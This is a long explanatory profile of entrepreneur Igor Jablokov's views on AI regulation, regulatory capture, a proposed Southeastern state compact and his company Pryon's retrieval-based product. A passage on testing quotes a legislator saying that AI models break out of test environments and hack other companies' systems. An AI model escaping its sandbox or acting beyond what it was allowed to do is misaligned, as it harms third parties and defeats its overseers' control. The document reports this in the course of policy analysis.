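# Igor Jablokov on AI regulation, responsibility and industry accountability

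## Who Igor Jablokov is and where he has stated his views

Igor Jablokov (born 1975) is a technology entrepreneur and the founder and chairman of Pryon, a company in Raleigh, North Carolina, that sells AI software to businesses and government agencies. He worked on speech technology at IBM and then founded Yap, a speech-recognition company that Amazon bought in 2011. Since 2023 he has used interviews and conference talks to criticise the largest AI companies. He argues that they shape regulation to keep rivals out, and that the leading laboratories broke rules their own field once followed. He also thinks that whoever makes a large AI model should be accountable for what other people build on it.

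That last argument depends on how the industry divides its work. A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, on which companies build many different applications. A model maker trains such a model and sells or gives access to it. An application builder makes a product using someone else's model, such as a legal research tool that runs on one of OpenAI's models. Jablokov also complains often about hallucinations, the false statements that an AI model presents as fact. He is impatient with talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work.

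### From IBM to Pryon

Jablokov spent his first years in Greece, grew up in Philadelphia and Montreal, and studied computer engineering at Penn State. He joined IBM in Charlotte in 1996, according to *The journey, ambitions and counsel of AI pioneer Igor Jablokov*, an early 2025 profile in Business North Carolina. The fullest account of his work there is his own, in an interview with Triangle Tweener Talks, a podcast about start-ups in the Raleigh-Durham area. He began as a research engineer in microelectronics and took over an early AI group in 2002. He had emailed the group so often that its members offered him the job to make him stop. The group worked largely on speech. IBM then moved people off the work because it saw no business case, and Jablokov compares the company to Kodak, which had digital photography but failed to sell it. He also describes Google and Microsoft as complacent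 incumbents in his later predictions about them.

Jablokov and his brother Victor founded Yap in 2006. It turned speech into text, mainly for telephone carriers that offered written voicemail and for firms that analysed recorded calls. Amazon bought the company in September 2011 for an undisclosed price. Jablokov told Triangle Tweener Talks that he had not wanted to sell, but that he was by then a minority shareholder and his investors, hurt by the 2008 downturn, were keen to get out. Yap had $14,000 in the bank on the day the deal closed. He also described a meeting in New York at which Google's representatives pushed a written offer across the desk and told him to sign it on the spot. In an interview for the University of North Carolina (Pierce, 2024, *Founders Forum*), he recalled lawsuits, about a dozen law firms and people who tried to destroy Yap to stop the sale to Amazon. These are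 one side's memories, but they help to explain why he talks about technology giants as he does, even though he did well out of selling to one.

He left Amazon after helping to write a strategic plan, then turned to national security and held the Eisenhower fellowship in 2013 and the Truman fellowship in 2014. In 2017 he founded Pryon. He says the name was Amazon's codename for the Alexa project. Pryon's software uses a client's own documents to answer employees' questions.

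Jablokov was Pryon's chief executive throughout 2023, and the World Economic Forum's *Igor Jablokov* profile still gave him that title in October 2024. By early 2025, Business North Carolina was calling him founder and chairman, with Chris Mahl, who had joined in 2021, as chief executive. Some later introductions still use the old title, but chairman is the current one, and the N.C. Department of Information Technology's *AI Leadership Council Members* listed him that way in mid-2026.

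### The claims about Alexa, Siri and Watson

Hosts and journalists tend to introduce Jablokov as one of the people behind Alexa, Siri and Watson. These three claims come mainly from him or his company, and some are stronger than others.

The claim about Alexa is the best supported. Amazon certainly bought Yap, and it released a voice assistant three years later. The Aspen Security Forum's *Igor Jablokov* page reproduces a company biography that calls Yap's inventions "the nucleus" for Alexa, Echo and Fire TV. The introduction to Semafor's June 2023 interview, *The web as we know it ended in 2022*, says Yap underpinned the technology that became Alexa. Confino (2023), in *The founder who sold the startup that would become Amazon's Alexa*, a report for the business magazine Fortune, calls Yap the assistant's "skeleton". Neither article names a source for this. It is quite plausible that Yap's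 engineers and code went into Alexa, but that doesn't establish how much of the finished product came from them, and Jablokov had left long before the launch.

The Siri claim is harder to accept. In *Lessons from a Pioneer*, another interview, Jablokov said that Yap worked secretly with Apple on the prototype of what became Siri. He said on Triangle Tweener Talks that this was before the first iPhone came out in mid-2007. But Apple acquired Siri in 2010 by buying a start-up of the same name, which had grown out of the research institute SRI International. Yap may have done some speech work for Apple before then, but that would not mean Siri was developed from it.

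Jablokov says that his IBM group discovered a "baby version" of Watson, and that nobody called it Watson at the time. He describes statistical speech recognition, which used features modelled on the human ear and language models that counted short runs of words. IBM's Watson became famous in 2011 for answering quiz questions on television, about five years after he left. Calling his group's work a "precursor" may be fair in the loose sense that both were part of IBM's work on human language.

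Smaller details also differ between accounts. He came to the United States at four according to Business North Carolina, and at six according to the podcast. These differences don't affect whether he is right about regulation, but his background matters because he often argues from experience, as one of the field's "old guard". His complaint about broken norms relies on his memory of what researchers would and would not do twenty years ago, so his years at IBM are more relevant to it than any link with Alexa. He recalls that people entered the field then to make computers usable for blind and elderly people, to stop drivers from texting, and to translate between languages.

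### His business interests and public roles

Pryon competes for corporate customers with Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, all of which Jablokov criticises. He told Semafor that big technology companies expected AI to strengthen their businesses, but that it was really an opening for upstarts, and Pryon is one of them. If its product works as he says, strict rules on hallucinations or on copyrighted training data would probably burden Pryon less than its larger rivals. This commercial interest is relevant to his criticisms but does not refute them.

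The company had raised $55 million by June 2023. That September it raised another $100 million in a round led by the U.S. Innovative Technology Fund, the billionaire Thomas Tull's vehicle for backing companies that sell to both commercial and government customers. Soon afterwards, Confino reported a valuation of around $410 million, citing the data firm PitchBook. In early 2025, Business North Carolina reported that the company had about 100 employees, fewer than ten of them in Raleigh.

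Some of his investors made their names at the companies he attacks. On Triangle Tweener Talks, he listed Jim Breyer, an early Facebook backer who sat on its board, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. He also named Sam Palmisano, who once ran IBM.

JD Vance, US vice president since January 2025, was also an early supporter. Jablokov told Business North Carolina that Vance "led our Series A round", the first large round after the seed money, and introduced him to other investors. The magazine dates the investment to 2019 and says that Vance served on Pryon's board for two years before winning a Senate seat in 2022, and that the two men remain in contact. Accounts differ on where Vance was working when he invested. Business North Carolina says he was at Mithril Capital, investor Peter Thiel's firm, while Jablokov mentioned Steve Case, the co-founder of AOL, on the podcast. Jablokov,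 who comments on federal AI policy, has therefore had a business relationship with the second-highest official in the administration that now makes it.

Pryon also has government customers. Jablokov named the Air Force among the organisations that use its technology, along with Dell, Nvidia and the World Economic Forum, and said that most of the company's sales are "white labeled", meaning that other firms offer the software under their own brands. He accuses large companies of welcoming regulation because it works as a moat against newcomers. Yet on the podcast he said that he relishes complexity in his own business because it "creates a technical moat", and went straight on to discuss the certifications and accreditations that Pryon needs. When his host, Scot Wingo, then remarked that the difficulty of selling to government keeps many start-ups out, Jablokov did not object. Earning a hard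 certification is different from lobbying for one, but he evidently knows from his own business how such requirements can limit competition.

His public roles are mostly advisory. The N.C. Department of Information Technology (2025) named him in November 2025 to the state's AI Leadership Council, an advisory body co-chaired by the secretaries of information technology and commerce. Other members include state legislators, a consumer-protection lawyer from the state's justice department, executives from IBM, SAS and Bank of America, and an official of the AFL-CIO trade union federation. He had earlier served on Governor Josh Stein's transition team. Speaking about that work, he told Triangle Tweener Talks that he wanted a tax credit for people who invest in young companies, and that the state should have asked the owners of new data centres to give some of their AI chips to local start-ups.

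Jablokov is a regent of the Potomac Institute, a policy research organisation in the Washington area. Its profile, *Igor Jablokov*, describes him as building AI systems that stay under human control and gain authority only as they prove themselves. It also credits him with seeing early that the abilities of AI models had exceeded institutions' capacity to check their output.

### Where he has spoken

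Jablokov has stated his views on AI policy mostly in interviews and conference remarks. He talks quickly and figuratively, so the exact wording of any single passage should not be given too much weight. Several of his hosts were friendly. Wingo leads the Triangle Tweener Fund, an early investor in Pryon. MarketScale, which published his comments on the 2023 executive order, is a platform companies use to turn their experts' knowledge into articles. Semafor, Fortune and The Deep View are ordinary news outlets, though only Semafor's interviewer pressed him much.

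The main statements, in order, are these:

- June 2023, interview with Semafor. He predicted that within five years brands nobody had heard of would dominate AI, and said that big companies like regulation that makes it harder for others to enter.
- July 2023, interview in Leaders Magazine's *An AI Knowledge Platform*. Companies grabbing for market share, he said, had often ignored the ethical guidelines that the field had spent decades developing. The editors introduced him as a believer in slowing the deployment of AI until principles and protections exist.
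- October 2023, Fortune's CEO Initiative conference in Washington. He told the audience that they were afraid of AI because "Big Tech are apex predators", and forecast a backlash in favour of safety and trusted content, as Confino reported.
- Late 2023, MarketScale. Jablokov, in *President Biden's AI Executive Order is an Imperfect but Needed First Step*, called the order "pretty good scaffolding" and objected to model makers who want government to regulate only the applications. The piece carries his byline, but a writer named James Kent put it together from his spoken answers. It has no date. President Biden signed the order on 30 October, and MarketScale's *Igor Jablokov* contributor page, last updated on 19 December, gives a likely end point.
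- Apparently 2024, a leadership conference in North Carolina. He proposed that southeastern states align their AI laws in a regional compact. Business North Carolina's *Raleigh tech CEO says AI needs Southeast regional regulation* refers to Pryon's $100 million round as "last year", which is the best evidence for the date.
- Early 2025, Triangle Tweener Talks. He listed five taboos that he says the leading AI companies broke, and called it nonsense to claim to be working towards AGI, which he thinks cannot exist on the present kind of hardware.
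- March 2025, a podcast interview apparently recorded the month before, The Deep View's *The five taboos that Silicon Valley broke* (2025). He went through the same five taboos with the host, Ian Krietzberg, but was less dismissive about the long run: a machine that learns by itself might come from a lone inventor in a garage, he said, more probably than from a trillion-dollar company.
- March 2026, a podcast from the defence software company Second Front. Second Front's *AI, Trust, and the Cognitive Battlefield with Igor Jablokov* (2026) deals with public distrust of AI and with how governments should adopt it.

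He gave other interviews between these, including one with the website Unite.AI after the 2023 funding round. By mid-2024 he had also discussed the risks of AI and what to expect from regulation in *The future of AI*, on an investor's podcast called Fireside with VC. His January 2024 conversation with Pierce is about running a company and does not cover regulation.

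## The 2023 executive order and the proposed Southeastern compact

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It mostly assigned tasks to federal agencies, each with a deadline. Jablokov liked this approach, saying the order "gave a stopwatch" to agencies that had yet to work out what AI regulation meant in their own fields. The order's text, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-teaming, or deliberately attacking a system to find its flaws. The Labor Department had 180 days to report on how to help workers displaced by AI.

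Only a small part of the order put duties on private companies. Developers of the most powerful foundation models had to tell the government about their training plans, the results of their red-team tests and how they protected their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. No model known in 2023 had reached 10^26. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them, but the order did not require anyone to get permission to train or release a model.

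Jablokov called this "pretty good scaffolding" because the agencies would have to build the rules on top of it. He also approved of the speed. He said governments had been slow to regulate social media, where election interference and vaccine disinformation then spread, and were trying to act earlier this time. His rule of thumb was that researchers may set caution aside in a small setting, with academic partners or national laboratories, but not with a product released to the whole world.

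Jablokov expected the work to continue as a bipartisan effort because everybody was worried about AI. But President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, as one of 78 items in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). Three days later he signed another order (Federal Register, 2025) telling his advisers to review everything that agencies had done under Biden's. Congress had never put the reporting duty into statute, so a new president could remove it by executive order.

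### Why large firms might welcome regulation

Jablokov praised the order but warned that the largest AI companies would try to turn regulation to their own advantage. Economists use the term regulatory capture for cases where firms come to shape the rules that govern them for their own benefit. Jablokov's version of the idea is close to the classic one, which George Stigler set out in 1971.

Jablokov argues that new technologies tend to demote the leading companies of the previous era, and he told Confino that the technology giants were "panicking" at the thought of joining AOL, Motorola and Yahoo. They also have the means to protect themselves. Jablokov told Semafor he once asked Hugh McColl, the banker who built up Bank of America, about regulators. McColl answered that banks always paid better than the regulators did and so stayed a step ahead of them. Jablokov added that Meta and Google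 also have great lobbyists.

A firm in that position can accept rules that cost it little but cost a newcomer a lot. Suppose that compliance takes $2 million a year in lawyers, audits and paperwork. A company with $100 billion in revenue would hardly notice, but a start-up with $10 million would spend a fifth of its revenue. Jablokov said the large firms want "enough regulation to keep out competition", so long as it leaves them free to act as they like. He had seen the same thing in banking, and he took the companies' frequent visits to Capitol Hill as a sign of it. Customers eventually get higher prices, more advertising and worse products from the one supplier left.

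The same argument underlay his "apex predators" speech of 3 October 2023, four weeks before Biden signed the order. In that speech he blamed people's fear of AI on who builds it, which is probably too simple. On the same day the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, published a report on consumers' worries about AI, which ranged from how companies build the technology to how other businesses use it. The McColl story does not prove much either. It explains why regulators might fall behind an industry, but regulators who have fallen behind could just as easily write rules that hurt the big firms by mistake.

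Biden's order doesn't fit the theory well. Its main requirement applied only to the few companies that could afford the largest training runs, and smaller developers had nothing to report. It also told agencies to stop dominant firms from using their control of chips, computing power and data against competitors. Jablokov noticed the passages on small business and took them as a sign that the administration saw the danger. But these passages were fairly weak. The Small Business Administration was to prioritize allocating up to $2 million in bonus prizes for start-up accelerators, and the order only encouraged the Federal Trade Commission to consider using its powers.

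His forecast to Semafor that unknown brands would come to dominate AI is another test of the argument. The deadline is mid-2028, so he could still be right. In late 2026 the strongest public models come from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Google is the kind of incumbent he had in mind, and OpenAI was already famous when he spoke. Anthropic fits his forecast best, since few people outside the field knew its name in mid-2023. But Amazon invested $4 billion in it that September, so its rise did not come at the expense of every giant. DeepSeek, a Chinese company founded a month after the interview, became known worldwide in early 2025 but did not come to dominate.

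Jablokov's forecast that unknown brands will take over is also in tension with his warning that incumbents could use regulation to shut out newcomers. Such regulation would make it hard for unknown brands to succeed, and capture is less of a threat if they will win anyway. Jablokov could answer that the giants will try to shut newcomers out and fail. The record since 2023 can't settle this because the United States has had so little binding federal regulation of AI models. The cost of complying with federal rules therefore doesn't explain why there are so few leading developers. A more likely cause is the need for capital, and Jablokov told Semafor how much of it a company like his needs "just to turn our lights on".

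### Who else makes the capture argument

He was most likely referring to OpenAI. In May 2023 its chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the most capable AI models and be able to revoke those licences. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies or open-source developers, who publish models for anyone to download. Critics saw a market leader asking for rules that would keep competitors from catching up. Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the Australian Financial Review that October that some large companies were stoking fears of human extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source models.

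Ng and Jablokov both see regulatory capture as a problem but disagree about the remedy. Ng thinks governments should regulate what people do with AI, not the underlying models. Jablokov regards that as a way for model makers to avoid responsibility. People who believe in regulatory capture can therefore support different rules, and since 2023 people on nearly every side have used the argument. JD Vance, who had sat on Pryon's board, said in Paris in February 2025 that when a massive incumbent asks for safety regulation, governments should ask whom it would benefit. By then his administration had revoked the 2023 order that Jablokov praised.

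The companies have split, mostly over state laws. In March 2025 OpenAI proposed to the White House that federal policy override, or preempt, state AI rules for companies that voluntarily cooperated with the federal government. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz also wants a single national standard and says that a patchwork of state laws would hurt start-ups most. In August 2025 the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million.

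Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, by contrast, opposed a plan to freeze state AI laws for ten years, which the Senate rejected 99 to 1 in July 2025. That September the company endorsed SB 53, a California law that requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans. In February 2026 it gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear.

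Jablokov's theory can explain most of this. A weak national rule that wipes out stronger state ones is close to what he said the giants would seek, and Sacks's accusation against Anthropic is nearly his own. But because the theory can explain both a company's opposition to a law and its support for one, it needs a further test. The best test is probably which companies the law burdens most. SB 53 puts its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so it is hard to see how it keeps start-ups out.

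### A compact of Southeastern states

Jablokov's own remedy is a regional organisation of states "where we align all the laws" on the use of AI in education, health care, defence and other fields. He proposed it to lawmakers, lobbyists and business people in North Carolina. He argued that one state alone has little power over Google, Facebook or Amazon, and that the companies "can divide and conquer", but that they would have to conform if a whole region adopted the same rules. He expected them to be "super annoyed and lobby hard to change it".

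The proposal has little detail. The report in Business North Carolina mentions no specific rule that the states would share, and defence is largely a federal matter. The reasoning about bargaining power is sound up to a point, because a company can more easily withhold a product from one small state, or persuade its legislature to pass a weak law, than do the same with ten states at once. A compact would also partly address the industry's complaint about the patchwork, since one set of rules would replace several.

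His model was the Southeastern regional banking pact of the 1980s. Federal law then barred a bank holding company (a company that owns banks) from buying a bank in another state unless that state's law expressly allowed it. States could therefore choose which companies to admit. Massachusetts passed a law in 1982 admitting companies from other New England states, and Connecticut and Rhode Island followed in 1983 (Buynak and Balazsy, Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, 1984). Georgia then admitted companies from nine other Southeastern states on condition that those states did the same. Florida and South Carolina passed similar laws.

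North Carolina's version took effect on 1 January 1985. It admitted banks from the District of Columbia and the former Confederate states except Texas, once those places admitted North Carolina's banks. *Southern Banks Charge Ahead*, published in Southern Changes, said that the law and its counterparts elsewhere would virtually recreate the Confederacy as an economic unit.

The result, which people called the Southeast Compact, was a set of separate but compatible state statutes, not a compact in the constitutional sense of a binding agreement between states. The North Carolina General Assembly called its statute the Regional Reciprocal Banking Act. The lack of a single agreement may be why sources disagree on the number of members. Business North Carolina counts ten, American Banker's *NationsBank fights to end regional pact* counts nine, and a later American Banker article, *NC giants watched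 for moves to expand under interstate law*, counts eleven.

The New York banks that these laws shut out went to court. They lost in June 1985, when the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Northeast Bancorp v. Board of Governors, FRS*, upheld the Massachusetts and Connecticut statutes. All the justices who took part agreed. The challengers had three constitutional arguments:

- The Commerce Clause normally stops states from discriminating against businesses from elsewhere. But Congress had let the states decide which outside banks to admit, and the U.S. Supreme Court held that state actions which Congress plainly authorises are safe from attack on this ground.
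- The Compact Clause forbids states to make certain agreements with each other unless Congress consents. The justices doubted that there was any agreement here, because the states had set up no joint body and each could repeal its law whenever it liked. Even if there was one, it took no power away from the federal government.
- Equal protection requires a reason for treating some companies worse than others. Keeping local banks independent and close to their borrowers was reason enough.

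States could pass matching AI laws without asking Congress, just as they did for banks, and each could leave when it wished. The Commerce Clause ruling applies less well to AI because, as Gray stressed in a law review article on the case, it rested on the Bank Holding Company Act of 1956. No federal statute invites states to favour AI companies from their own region. A compact that set the same rules for firms in Raleigh and San Francisco should be fairly safe legally, but one that favoured Southeastern firms would invite the Commerce Clause challenge that the banks' lawyers defeated.

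### Whether the banking pact helps his case

That difference matters because the purpose of the banking pact was to favour the region's own firms. It kept New York banks out while Southern banks bought each other and grew. It worked very well. The number of Southern banks among the country's ten largest rose from zero in 1985 to four by 2005. A lawyer for First Union, a big Charlotte bank, told the Roanoke Times in March 1994 that the pact had done what it was designed to do.

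It is an odd example of how to restrain powerful companies, however, because North Carolina's three largest banks, NCNB, Wachovia and First Union, were eager for the state's law. Citicorp, the largest of the excluded New York banks, had an obvious interest in opposing such laws, but its complaint resembles those Jablokov makes in interviews. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Suit by Giant Citicorp Casts a Shadow Over Regional Interstate Banking*, Citicorp's spokesman said that states had perhaps listened too much to "a small number of bankers whose only idea is to restrict competition".

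Hugh McColl was the chief executive of NCNB in those years. Hills, in *The Rise of Southern Banking and the Disparities Among the States*, quotes him celebrating the merger that turned NCNB into NationsBank and saying that Southern banks had last been powerful before the Civil War. Jablokov uses McColl's remark about regulators to show how big firms stay ahead of the rules, but McColl was also among the main beneficiaries of the rules that Jablokov wants to copy.

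The pact's end fits the capture theory even better, because NationsBank supported the regulation while it kept competitors out and turned against it when it got in the bank's way. The pact required a member bank to keep 80% of its deposits in the Southeast. That rule held NationsBank back once it had become the fifth-largest bank in the country, so it campaigned state by state to dissolve the pact. When North Carolina left, the state's banks could buy others in about 35 states. NationsBank bought BankAmerica of San Francisco in 1998 and took its name.

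This doesn't make the compact a bad idea, but it suggests that Jablokov is conflating two aims: helping Southeastern AI companies grow and making the giants behave better. The banking pact is a good precedent for growth, which would obviously benefit his own company in Raleigh. Making the giants behave better would require common rules of conduct and somebody to enforce them, and the banking pact had very little of either.

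### Federal pressure on the states

In its report of the speech, Business North Carolina predicted that a regional compact would bring federal pressure against differing state rules. That pressure came without a compact when President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025) on 11 December 2025. The order directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and tied some federal broadband money to the AI rules that a state adopts.

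The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) for 21 January list Jablokov, a member of the state advisory body, as present when Teena Piccione, then the state's secretary of information technology, explained that Washington might audit states whose policies conflicted with the federal framework and withdraw funds. Piccione saw no conflict with the council's own work. But any state that adopted strict rules as part of a compact would risk its own federal funding, and the poorest members would have the most reason to drop out.

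An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself. Congress can, but the leading proposals there would leave stronger state laws in force. "The strongest AI bills yet" (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major plans to regulate the most advanced models, none of which had become law by 4 December. All three would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act comes closest to what Altman asked for in 2023, since developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. The other two are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft that would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of what their models do.

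Meanwhile the administration has set up its own testing scheme. An order of 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government access to a new model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says officials will use a classified process to decide which models the scheme covers, based on the models' abilities in cyberattack and defence. Participation is voluntary, and the paper notes that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline. It also notes that some of the scheme's tasks resemble those in Biden's order, so Jablokov's forecast of continuity was not entirely wrong.

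It is unclear how voluntary the scheme is in practice. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and they stayed off the market until 1 July. "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (Lawfare, October 2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing. This is some evidence against Jablokov's view that large firms get only the rules they find acceptable. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework. That gives Jablokov a new reason to worry, because outsiders can't tell whether rules favour the incumbents if they can't read them.

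### North Carolina's roadmap

North Carolina, the state Jablokov wanted to lead the compact, has since published an AI plan that does not include it. Governor Josh Stein's office released the plan, the North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Statewide AI Strategic Roadmap*, on 1 July 2026 (N.C. Department of Information Technology, *Governor Stein Announces AI Strategic Roadmap*, 2026). It has 17 goals and 25 recommendations, with completion dates through December 2028. Most of them concern training, jobs and the state government's own use of AI. The state was due to set minimum standards by September 2026 that AI tools must meet before its agencies use them. AI systems are not to make the final decision on anyone's government benefits.

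The recommendation most relevant to private companies is a package of laws for the 2027 legislative session. It would cover child safety, including a standard duty of care, baseline data privacy, and protection against fraud aimed at older people. Another recommendation would have data centre developers disclose how much energy and water they use. The plan mentions other states mainly as partners for sharing cyber-threat information and for joint projects, and it does not propose aligning their laws.

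The roadmap is not evidence of Jablokov's own views. He attended the council's meetings in January and April, but the minutes do not record which member said what. The North Carolina AI Leadership Council's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) show that he was absent on 9 June, when 16 members voted to adopt the roadmap and one, an official of the state AFL-CIO, voted against it. He has, however, asked elsewhere for something similar to one of its recommendations, that the state explore giving start-ups and universities access to computing power in exchange for research on AI safety.

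## Pryon as his example of a responsible AI vendor

Jablokov presents his own company as proof that an AI vendor can behave better than the big laboratories. He told Leaders Magazine that Pryon built its technology around a core set of ethics, and that this is "the model all AI creators should follow". He bases his case on a view of what any vendor owes to other people and on a particular product design.

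### What he thinks a vendor owes

Most model makers sell access through an API, which lets a customer's software send requests to the model and get replies. They earn money from that traffic, so Jablokov expects them to "wash their hands" of what customers do with it and to ask governments to regulate only the applications. He compares them to social media companies, which he says tolerate abusive accounts because advertisers pay for audience size. As an example of the harm, he describes a hacker using a model to break into a medical records site and the model maker then saying sorry. Pryon, by contrast, chooses who gets access to its platform, and he says it won't disown what those users build there.

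Some politicians now want something like Jablokov's rule that risky systems should go to universities and national laboratories before they reach the public. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, report that the draft SAFE AI Act would have government evaluators test models before companies deploy them. Celeste Maloy, the Republican among its three sponsors, wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before their models are widely used.

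But his rule lets researchers drop their caution during the trial, which looks less safe than it did in 2023. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems" when her office announced an outline of the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Jahangir (2026) writes in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* that recent incidents have also intensified the debate in Europe over who is responsible for harm that AI agents do during testing. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself on websites and other computer systems.) The SAFE draft would require tests before a company uses a model even internally, which is earlier than Jablokov's rule would require them.

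Jablokov makes a claim about responsibility here but leaves the legal questions open. He does not appear to have proposed a liability statute, compulsory insurance or strict liability, under which a company pays for harm it causes even if it was careful.

### One question, step by step

Pryon's product uses a form of retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a system first finds relevant documents and then has a language model answer from them. Jablokov's standard, based on this product, is that the client controls the documents or has licensed them, the vendor does not train its model on them, and every answer cites its source. Limits on who may read a document must also apply to answers drawn from it, and people must make the final decision.

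Jablokov gave Krietzberg the example of someone asking how many ice cream cones their business sold when it was 73 degrees out, which is easier to ask than to answer. The person asking might manage one shop in a chain.

The software reads and indexes the files the company gives it before anyone asks a question. Because the company chose the files, the sales figures can't come from a stranger's web page. The temperatures have to come from outside the company, and Jablokov says the system must check, among other things, that there is a licence for the weather data. None of this will correct a cashier's mistake in the sales records.

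The system then checks which records the manager may see. In SiliconANGLE's *The historical roots, present challenges and future possibilities of AI* (2023), Jablokov explains that Pryon keeps the controls a client has already placed on each document and can also consider the user's location. The manager therefore can't see another shop's sales. But if the manager meant the whole chain by "we", the system might return one shop's total without warning that it had left out the rest. It will also copy any error in the client's permissions.

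Next, the system searches the records, which requires picking a time period and deciding whether sorbet counts as ice cream. A wrong choice would produce a precise answer to a different question. The language model then writes the reply. Even with the right records, it may add them up wrongly or fill in a missing day with a plausible number.

Attribution lets the manager open the sales report and check the answer. This works very well when the answer is a sentence in a document, but here the system calculated the total from several records and no single page contains it, so a link to a genuine report would not prove that the total is right.

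The rule against training on customer data doesn't improve accuracy but addresses a separate risk, that a competitor using the same vendor's model might extract the chain's sales figures from it.

Finally, the manager decides how much ice cream to order. The manager would probably notice if the system reported 40,000 cones for one small shop, but not if it reported 400 instead of 340. The Potomac Institute describes human control as keeping accountability with the people responsible for decisions. That is sensible, but it also lets a vendor blame the customer's employee for trusting a bad answer, which is close to the avoidance of responsibility that Jablokov objects to.

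### How often such systems are wrong

Jablokov told SiliconANGLE that Pryon avoids hallucinations because it uses language models only to model language and keeps them separate from the client's content. Companies that sell legal research tools have made similar promises, which researchers at Stanford and Yale tested in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025). They put about 200 legal questions to tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters that look up legal sources before answering. They counted a reply as a hallucination if it got the law wrong or cited a source that did not support it. The tools hallucinated on between 17% and 33% of the questions. GPT-4, working without a legal database, did so on 43%, so retrieval reduced hallucinations but left many. One tool described a standard for abortion laws as current although the Supreme Court had overruled it in 2022.

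Retrieval can make a model give more wrong answers. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues (2025) found that Google's Gemma model answered about 10% of questions wrongly when it had no passages, but 66% when the retrieved passages did not contain enough information. The extra text seems to have made the model more likely to guess when it should have declined to answer.

Attribution can also fail. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists from 22 public broadcasters grade about 3,000 answers that ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity gave to questions about the news. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. These assistants search the open web, so the result is weaker evidence about a closed company system than the legal study is.

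The models in these tests are old by late 2026, and newer ones probably misread their sources less often. A company's holiday policy is also easier to interpret than American case law. But a better model can't quote a document the search missed, and it may have no way to detect that a file is out of date.

Jablokov told Leaders Magazine that Pryon's answers were more than 90% accurate on a client's first day, with no custom code or model training. He did not describe the test behind the figure or say whether a refusal to answer counted as an error. No independent test of it appears to be public. He also told SiliconANGLE that the product arrives at a new client as "an empty vessel", with no advance information about the content it will receive, so it is hard to see how one figure could hold for every client. And 90% is not very high for some of the places where he wants to sell. If a hospital's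 staff asked 2,000 questions a day, up to 200 of the answers could be wrong.

The figure is more plausible for the product he described in 2023, which worked by "extracting answers". A system that copies passages word for word can choose the wrong one, but it can't make up a sentence. By 2025 he was telling Krietzberg about a system that reasons in several steps and assembles a compound answer, which leaves more room for error.

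He also told Krietzberg that "we practically invented" RAG. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, a 2020 paper by Patrick Lewis and colleagues, most of them at Facebook's AI laboratory. Lewis's team joined a language model to a searchable index of 21 million Wikipedia passages and trained the search and the writing together. Pryon dates from 2017, so its engineers may well have built something similar on their own. But the basic method of finding passages and taking an answer from them was already public. In 2017, Danqi Chen and colleagues published a system that did this with Wikipedia, and in 2011 IBM's Watson searched a large store of documents to answer quiz questions. It would be fairer to call Pryon an early commercial developer of the idea.

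### Whether the standard suits general-purpose models

Pryon's safeguards depend on a client that owns the documents, knows its employees and can find out which source is right. The maker of a general-purpose model usually has no such client. Someone who asks a chatbot for a poem or computer code wants something that no document contains, so there is often no source to show.

The rule about licensed content is even harder to extend, because a language model is trained on enormous amounts of text. A company can take every answer from licensed documents and still rely on a model trained on unlicensed ones. This is a problem for Pryon too. Jablokov told Leaders Magazine that Pryon's platform uses large language models, but he did not say what text they were trained on.

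His demand that vendors choose their customers applies better to model makers that sell through an API, because they can check who their business customers are, watch for misuse and close accounts. They can't know millions of people the way Pryon knows a few corporate clients. But Pryon may not always know its users either, because most of its sales are white-labelled and another company usually deals with the people who use the software.

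Pryon already sells everything on the list, so a law requiring closed document collections and attribution would look rather like the regulatory capture Jablokov warns about. He does not seem to have asked for such a law, though, and access controls are a good idea in a hospital or a power plant regardless of who sells them. His commercial interest is more reason to doubt the 90% figure than the safeguards.

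### Who should pay for the harm

Andrew Ng defends regulating only AI applications by comparing an AI model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued in 2024 that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or make motors too small to be useful.

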